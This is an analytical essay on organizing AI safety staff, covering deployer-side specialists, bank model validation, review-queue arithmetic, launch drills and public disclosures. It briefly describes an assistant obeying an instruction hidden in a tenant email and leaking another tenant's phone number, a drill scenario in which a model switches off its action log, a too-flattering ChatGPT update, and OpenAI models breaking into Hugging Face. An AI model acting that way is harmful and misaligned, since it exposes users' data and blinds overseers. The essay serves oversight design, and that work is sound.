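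Many hazards don't exist until somebody connects a model to real data and gives it permissions. The developer can't see the insurer's customers, its claims or the shortcuts its staff take. The essay draws on Jens Rasmussen's work on how organizations under pressure to save money and effort drift toward unsafe practices, usually without anyone deciding to. For example, claims handlers might check every payment in January and one in ten by June, a change that only someone inside the insurer is likely to notice.

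The author then points to other safety-critical industries that put safety staff in the organizations that use a technology. The author counts nine such industries but describes at most eight, and some of the comparisons are stronger than others.

Cybersecurity is probably the closest comparison. A cloud provider secures its own infrastructure, and its customers have to secure what they put there. But an earlier version of *Why AI safety should live wherever AI is deployed* admits that employing one or one and a half security specialists per hundred employees has had disappointing results. The revised version adds that a team skilled at protecting networks may not be able to tell whether a medical model disadvantages some patients, so handing AI safety to the security chief is not enough.

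Aviation partly supports the argument. An airline can't redesign its aircraft, but it has its own safety managers because it controls how crews fly and how mechanics maintain the planes. But an airline's safety manager had little chance of spotting the danger in the 737 MAX's MCAS software, because the pilots' manual didn't mention it. A deployer's specialist depends on the supplier's honesty in the same way.

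Medicine has a reporting system that most AI deployers lack. Hospitals can catch side effects that drug trials missed, because regulation requires reports that someone can then compare. A small firm that reports a strange answer to its AI supplier may never learn whether other customers saw the same thing.

The bigger problem is that these industries are dangerous or heavily regulated, so their practices aren't evidence that a company needs a specialist when its AI could do little harm. An office building with an elevator has a maintenance contract, a visiting inspector, and someone who knows how to take the elevator out of service, but no elevator engineer on staff. Many small deployers are in a similar position.

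### Cost and scarce expertise

One objection is that most organizations can't afford a specialist, and that there wouldn't be enough specialists if they could. According to the essay, the shortage is of paid positions. MATS, a research training program, accepts about 4 to 7 percent of its applicants, so many capable people must be looking for a way into the field.

This shows that many people want to do research, but a rejected applicant may know nothing about insurance claims or hospital triage. In the IAPP's 2024 survey, 32 percent of respondents named budgets as an obstacle to governing AI and 31 percent named a shortage of qualified AI professionals, so expertise seems to be about as scarce as money. Nearly half said their organizations didn't understand the technology well enough.

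The author also replies that the organizations that matter most are those whose products reach hundreds of thousands of people a year, and that enough people exist to staff those. This is more realistic, but it gives up much of the claim about every organization. What remains is a sliding scale:

| People the system affects each week | Suggested staffing |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 | One part-time owner who can halt the system, with a second reviewer when needed |
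| Thousands, up to a million | A named function with full-time staff |
| More than a million, or any critical infrastructure | An owner, independent validators and internal auditors |

The scale is useful, but counting people is a crude measure of danger. A bookkeeping agent that serves four employees but can empty the company's bank account would fall into the lowest tier. It would rank much higher under the OCC's approach, which considers consequences and permissions.

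The essay cites a survey by Sinch, a communications company, of 2,527 business decision-makers as evidence that in-house expertise helps. Of the organizations that ran AI agents to communicate with customers, 74 percent had shut one down or rolled one back. Among those with the most mature governance, the figure was 81 percent. The author concludes that well-governed organizations notice more failures. That's plausible, but they may also run more agents or riskier ones.

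The author concedes that developers have to deal with some dangers. An insurer that rents a model, for example, cannot stop that model from helping someone else build a biological weapon.

### From internal consultants to team members

A deployer that employs people who understand AI has to decide whether they should advise the product teams or join them. Stray, Østvold and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team*, studied this choice at a Norwegian bank and insurer with about 2,300 employees. They held 18 interviews with 15 people, observed ten meetings and spent ten days in the offices of each of two teams. They studied AI development rather than safety, so their findings apply to safety staff only by analogy.

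Data scientists at the company had traditionally worked outside the software teams as "internal consultants", but two became full members of a temporary seven-person team that built AI into existing products. A permanent product team of about ten also took on a data scientist. One participant said that waiting for other teams was the "biggest blocker" in a large organization, and that controlling the whole product made the work much easier.

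The data scientists still thought differently from the developers after joining the team. The developers considered a task done once data moved through the system, but the data scientists then began asking whether the results were good enough. A deployer needs someone to ask that before customers rely on the answers, which is a reason to have someone who does on the team.

The temporary team was separate from the permanent product team that would eventually own its work, and this caused problems. The project wasn't in the product team's plans, so the product team had little time to review the temporary team's code. In one case, somebody connected an AI component to an application that the company's advisers used every day, and the advisers noticed disruptions. The two teams' product managers had been holding status meetings, but the developers hadn't really talked to one another. When the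 product team moved to the floor below, one of its members said the move made no difference.

The researchers stopped collecting data before the planned handover, so the study can't show whether the product team could run the system safely afterwards. A handover is risky because the people who know the system's weaknesses move on to another project. Before its own handover, the insurer in the earlier example should name the person who will monitor the assistant and give that person time to work with the people who built it.

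### Independent validation in banks

A data scientist who joins a product team shouldn't be the only judge of the team's work. Banks have long handled this problem through model validation. They use statistical models to predict, for example, which borrowers will default, and a wrong prediction can cost them a lot of money.

American regulators issued joint guidance on the practice in 2011 and replaced it on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators, describes "effective challenge" by objective experts. They need enough expertise to criticize a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing to get it changed. Many of the responsible-AI specialists interviewed by researchers had the expertise but not the standing.

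Validation generally takes place before a bank first uses a model. For a model that predicts defaults, it would work roughly like this:

1. The validators examine the design, the assumptions and the data. They might find that the data came entirely from years of economic growth.
2. They compare predictions with outcomes. If the model gave a group of borrowers a 5 percent chance of default, about 5 percent of them should have defaulted.
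3. The bank keeps monitoring the model, because its customers and the economy change.

The same principles apply to models that a bank buys. The supplier may keep its code and data secret, but the bank should still learn what it can about the model's design, track its results and document any changes made for the bank's own use. If the bank urgently needs to use a model before validation is complete, it can limit the model's use and monitor it more closely.

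According to the guidance, the quality of validation depends on the rigor of the review "rather than on organizational structure", so a new reporting line alone won't ensure good validation. But the guidance doesn't treat structure as irrelevant, since it also mentions the conflicts of interest that can arise when developers and validators have different incentives.

Large banks have used separate validation for fifteen years, so it is practical for them. This record doesn't establish how many losses it prevented, because the regulators cite their own experience and industry feedback rather than comparing banks with and without it.

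The new guidance is also weaker than the factory-gate essay suggests. Both versions of the essay rely on the 2011 guidance, under which, the essay says, even a small institution never scales its controls down to zero. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says the replacement isn't enforceable, is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many AI problems themselves.

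Regulators have since filled part of the gap. In November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examiners that covers generative AI and agents, which it calls "super intelligence". The framework suggests that uses with more serious consequences may need more independent validation. But it creates no new supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that state agencies, which supervise about 79 percent of US banks, have a set of questions and risk tiers that their examiners may use.

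Other deployers can use this method without waiting for a regulator. The insurer could ask someone outside the claims department to collect 200 claims that experienced handlers had already settled, including some for water damage and a few forgeries. That person would run the assistant on them before launch, and the company would decide in advance how many errors would lead it to remove the assistant's authority to pay claims.

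The first step of validation is the hardest to copy, because the insurer can't inspect the data that trained the model. The results can also go out of date at any time, because the supplier can update a rented model whenever it likes, whereas a bank's own default model stays the same until the bank changes it. The validator should therefore repeat the test after every update, and the contract should require the supplier to announce updates beforehand.

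### A minimum for a small company

A company with 12 employees can't have a validation department, but it can do the following. The numbers are starting points.

- Name one owner and a deputy, either of whom may switch off any AI system without asking first. At least one of them should have no sales target or launch date that depends on it.
- Keep a one-page list of the AI systems in use, with what each one is for, what it can read, what it can do and how to switch it off.
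- Give each system read-only access at first. A person approves payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.
- Write about 30 test cases, including a few hostile ones, and rerun them whenever the supplier changes the model or the company connects a new tool.
- Spend an hour a month reading a sample of the system's output and any complaints about it.
- Pay an outside specialist for a review before letting AI affect anyone's health, credit or job. If the company can't afford the review, it shouldn't use AI for that purpose.

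Suppose the company manages rented apartments and uses an assistant to answer tenants' emails. When the supplier replaces the model, the owner reruns the test cases and finds that the assistant now obeys an instruction hidden in an email and reveals another tenant's phone number. The owner turns off the assistant's ability to send messages, tells the supplier, and has the staff answer by hand until the assistant passes the test again.

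This might take the owner two hours in a normal week. The company needs more than a part-time owner if the monthly checks keep running late, or if it wants to give an AI system a power that, if misused, could put the company out of business.

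## Testing a structure before and after adopting it

A company can work out some consequences of a structure on paper before adopting it. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 600 employees, about 400 of whom work in 25 building teams. A central group of 12 reviewers checks new models and major changes before release.

The building teams request an average of 9.5 reviews a month. The central review group can finish 10, yet builders complain that a review takes two months. The head of product wants to move the reviewers into the building teams, and the head of review wants to hire more reviewers. A third proposal is to keep the central group and appoint a champion in each team.

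### Why a nearly full queue is slow

The complaint makes sense even though the group can do slightly more work than it receives. Requests arrive unevenly and some reviews take much longer than others, so a group that is almost always busy has little time to catch up after a bad week.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, offers a simple estimate for a single queue:

average time to a finished review = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

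If a team can complete 10 reviews a month and receives 8 requests a month, the process takes 1 / (10 − 8), or 0.5 months, on average. With 9.5 requests, it takes 1 / (10 − 9.5), or 2 months. So 19 percent more requests make the process take four times as long. The review itself takes only a tenth of a month on average, and the rest is waiting.

Champions would take some requests out of this queue. If each of the 25 spends 15 percent of their working time on the role, together they use the equivalent of 25 × 0.15 = 3.75 full-time posts. If they settle 30 percent of the 9.5 monthly requests, 6.65 a month still reach the central group, and the average time falls to 1 / (10 − 6.65), or about 0.3 months.

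That is a large improvement, but hiring would do about as well. If capacity grows in proportion to staff, 3.75 more reviewers would raise it to about 13.1 reviews a month and bring the average time to 1 / (13.1 − 9.5), or about 0.28 months. The case for champions therefore also depends on their other advantages. They can notice a problem while the design is still easy to change, and the developer may find it easier to free part of 25 engineers' time than to recruit experienced reviewers.

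Dispersing the reviewers leads to the longest wait. Each team would have about half a reviewer, enough to finish 0.4 reviews a month, and would need 0.38. The formula gives a wait of 1 / (0.4 − 0.38), or 50 months. No team would wait four years, so teams would shorten reviews or skip them. The wait is so long because a reviewer in a quiet team no longer helps a busy one. Dispersed reviewers would know their products better and might work faster, but they would have to work more than twice as fast to bring the wait back to two months.

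| Design | Full-time posts | Average time to a finished review | Independence | Who sees the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, as now | 12 | 2 months | Strong, because the head of review sets pay | The central group, but late |
| Separate, with hiring | 15.75 | 0.28 months | Strong | The central group, somewhat earlier |
| Dispersed | 12 | 50 months on paper | Weak, because each team's manager sets pay | Nobody, unless the developer appoints someone |
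| Hybrid | 15.75 | 0.3 months | Strong for central reviewers, weak for champions | The central group, if champions record what they settle |

### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average, that review lengths vary widely, that the group takes requests in order, and that nobody withdraws a request. Real requests bunch together before big launches, so the worst waits will be longer than the formula predicts.

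The formula also treats the 12 reviewers as a unit that finishes one review before starting the next. If each reviewer works alone, the average review takes 1.2 months of one person's time, and the average total time can't fall below that, even with spare capacity. The developer should use the formula to compare designs rather than to promise dates.

Champions will probably settle the easy cases and leave the hard ones. If the easy cases take half as long as an average review, the remaining ones take longer than average, and the central group can finish only about 8.2 of them a month. The average time would be about 0.6 months instead of 0.3. That is still much shorter than two months, but hiring would be clearly faster.

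The formula's most serious omission is the quality of reviews, because it counts a careless review as a finished one. Champions would settle about 34 cases a year. If they wrongly cleared one in 20, one or two faulty changes a year would reach customers. It seems well worth having the central group recheck a fifth of the champions' decisions, which would add 0.57 reviews a month and raise the average time from 0.3 months to about 0.36.

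Given these numbers, the hybrid is a reasonable choice if the developer limits what champions can decide. The developer could sort its tasks by whether they need closeness or distance, then let champions approve routine changes, such as new wording in a chatbot's instructions. New models and new permissions would go to the central group. One named reviewer would assess each finished model, and the head of review could still delay a launch. If the teams sent only five requests a month, the existing group would finish a review in 0.2 months on average, and champions would be worth having only if they caught problems early.

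The developer could try the arrangement first by appointing champions in eight teams for three months. It should choose the teams at random, because teams that volunteer may already be more careful than the rest. Those eight teams would send only about nine requests in that time, and the other 17 about 19, which is too few to show whether champions miss rare, serious faults. The trial could still reveal practical problems, such as managers who never give champions the time they were promised.

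### Measures and how people can game them

The developer should start measuring before it changes its structure, or it will have nothing to compare the results with. Six measures cover most of what can go wrong.

| Measure | How someone can game it | A check |
|---|---|---|
| When builders first consult a specialist | Builders invite a reviewer to one early meeting and then ignore them until launch | Record the first design change that resulted from the advice |
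| Share of serious findings that builders fix before launch | Reviewers lower the severity of a finding, or builders split one easy repair into five | Have an auditor rate a sample again, and list every serious finding left open |
| Recommendations that executives overrule, with their names | Executives persuade specialists to withdraw the advice first | Count withdrawn and softened recommendations too |
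| Time from concern to decision | Managers start the clock late, or reject concerns quickly without reading them | Start at the first written message, and report the longest case as well as the median |
| Specialist turnover | Managers move unhappy specialists to other jobs inside the company | Count everyone who leaves safety work, and have an outsider ask them why |
| Who sets specialists' pay | An outside manager signs whatever the builders recommend | Compare the recommended raises with the final ones, and ask specialists who they think decides |

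Some of these numbers can be misleadingly good. Suppose reviewers make 20 recommendations in a quarter, executives overrule one, and the reviewers withdraw another seven under pressure. The overrule rate is only 5 percent, but builders avoided 40 percent of the recommendations. Turnover is also hard to interpret in a small group, since three departures from a group of 12 make a rate of 25 percent. The developer will usually learn more from the reasons people give for leaving than from the rate.

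An internal auditor, or someone else outside both the review group and the teams that build the AI, should collect the figures. Executives should be wary of tying bonuses to these figures, because that gives people another reason to game them.

Companies rarely seem to make this kind of measurement, or at least they rarely disclose it. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades nine AI companies on their safety practices in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). None scored above zero for tracking how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by recording the outcomes of reports and the length of investigations. The institute gives a zero when it finds no information, so some of the companies may keep such records privately.

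### Rehearsing a bad result

Evidence about how well a structure works accumulates slowly, and a developer might go a year without a serious dispute over a launch. The developer can test its escalation route sooner by sending a made-up finding through it a few days before a real launch.

The head of internal audit, a board member and a lawyer plan the exercise. They tell employees that a rehearsal will take place during the quarter, but don't give the date. The invented finding might be that the new model switched off the log of its actions in three of 40 test runs.

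1. On Monday, the auditor gives the finding and realistic test records to an evaluator who has agreed to take part. The launch is due on Friday.
2. On Tuesday morning, the evaluator reports the finding in the usual way. The planners choose a day when the head of review is on leave, so that the deputy has to act.
3. Observers note when each person learns of the finding, what that person does and whom they tell.
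4. The auditor ends the exercise when the chief executive decides, or earlier if somebody is about to alert a customer or a regulator.
5. Everyone involved learns the truth the same day and discusses what went wrong.

The rehearsal has failed if any of the following happens:

- The launch stays on schedule because nobody answered the report.
- People can't agree on who may delay the launch.
- The deputy has the authority to delay it but can't reach the chief executive or get into the launch system.
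- Security engineers or alignment researchers who could explain the finding never hear of it.
- Somebody asks the evaluator to soften the report or hold it until after Friday.
- Nobody records the reasons for the decision.

If the chief executive hears both sides, examines the evidence and decides to release the model with restrictions, the procedure has worked, even if the evaluator disagrees. A delayed launch can still hide a failure in the procedure. If the evaluator's message got through only because the evaluator used to work with the chief executive's assistant, the next evaluator may not have a connection like that.

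Rehearsals take up people's time in a busy week, and employees who have been through one may suspect that the next real alarm is another exercise. The developer should tell everyone to treat every finding as real until the auditor says otherwise, and should probably not hold one more than once a year. A small deployer could instead spend an hour talking through an invented case.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies whether they had held a full live emergency drill in the past 12 months. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, reported that it had. OpenAI described its response plans and said it had withdrawn a model in 2025, when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. Anthropic referred to its published documents. Withdrawing a model shows that the technical controls work but doesn't test whether an evaluator's objection can reach the chief executive before a launch.

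### Reorganizing without losing a duty

A rehearsal tests only the current arrangement, which the next reorganization may undo. Suppose that a year later the imaginary developer moves its red team under the vice president of research. The move looks complete because every red-teamer has a new manager, but nobody remembered to reassign the former team head's job of answering calls from an outside evaluator.

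The developer can avoid this by making a list of duties as well as a list of people.

Before the announcement:

- Write each duty as an action, such as "decide whether a test result is serious enough to report to the board". Ask the people who do the work what is missing.
- Put one person's name and one deputy's name beside each duty. "The safety team" doesn't count as a name.
- Record who will set the new owner's pay, and whether that manager is also responsible for launch dates.
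- Transfer the right to delay a launch, access to test records, computing time and places in meetings explicitly, because none of them necessarily moves with a job title.
- List every open finding and promised repair, with its new owner and date.

During the handover:

- Keep the old owner responsible until the new one accepts the duty in writing.
- Finish any launch that is only days away under the old arrangement, or postpone it.
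- Give the new names to on-call staff and outside evaluators.

Afterwards:

- After a month, call each emergency number and ask each new owner what they have done so far.
- After six months, compare staffing, budgets and the six measures with their earlier levels.

The developer may decide to drop a duty, and sometimes it should. The list should then name the executive who decided and give the reason, so that employees can challenge the decision.

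### What outsiders can see

Customers, journalists and regulators can't run these tests themselves. They depend mostly on system cards, safety frameworks and the disclosures that the law requires.

A system card, also called a model card, is the document a developer publishes about a model's tests and safeguards. It can show which dangers the developer tested for and which outside groups took part. It is weaker evidence of how much freedom those groups had, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their cards include. OpenAI also said that it deployed the model broadly among its own staff before outside testing ended.

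A model card can also describe a slightly different model from the one customers use. Google DeepMind told the institute that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between testing and release. The changes may have been harmless, but the model card omitted them, so its readers had no way to know about them.

Safety frameworks are a better source for finding out who approves a release. Meta's April 2026 framework requires its chief AI officer's approval, while its earlier framework did not name the decision-makers. Anthropic's April 2026 policy still gives the decision to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models posing greater risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. Neither document can show whether anyone has ever refused to approve a model.

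A California Legislature analysis of SB 53 notes that lawmakers removed risk assessments of internally used models from the public disclosures. The state receives summaries of these assessments in confidence. Outsiders therefore learn least about internal use, the stage at which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that a law the Illinois governor signed on July 6, 2026 requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, which California and New York do not. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, explains that auditors must get the unredacted versions of published documents and report whether the developer substantially complied with the framework requirements. But the audit duty begins only in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A compliance audit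 will also be of limited use if the developer's framework requires little.

Independent raters try to combine this evidence. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A to F for the Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026. The table shows the average grades in two areas and the institute's own scores for the quality of each company's whistleblowing policy.

| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety framework | Whistleblowing policy, out of 10 |
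|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | 5.7 |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | 5.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | 5.6 |
| Meta | D+ | C- | 4.7 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.5 |
| xAI | F | D | 1.0 |
| Z.ai | F | D- | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 0.0 |
| Mistral | F | F | 0.5 |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have whistleblowing policies of similar quality but quite different governance grades, partly because the experts also considered how companies had treated employees who spoke up. They found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. Meta, for example, had enforced an agreement that barred a former director from criticizing it.

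The governance grade is a poor guide to where safety teams sit. One of its four indicators covers the company's legal structure and mandate, and the other three cover whistleblowing. None covers who manages the evaluators or sets their pay, so the imaginary developer could earn the same grade with a separate, dispersed or hybrid structure. The safety framework grade is more relevant because it covers who decides on releases, who advises the decision-makers and who audits the process.

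The low grades partly reflect missing answers, because Z.ai skipped the survey's questions about whistleblowing, and Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the survey at all. The Future of Life Institute can't verify what companies tell it. Its evidence ends on June 3, 2026, before OpenAI put its safety teams under research and before the Hugging Face break-in. In early December the institute still listed this edition as its latest.

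One debatable recommendation in the index is that OpenAI end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. This would protect the group's good decisions, but only the board could then correct a bad one, and directors may take longer to settle a dispute over a launch. OpenAI could address much of the concern about overrides by publishing how often its leaders go against the group's advice. Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens already publish yearly whistleblowing statistics, according to the institute. Reporting how many launches its reviewers tried to delay probably wouldn't require a developer to reveal anything sensitive about its models.
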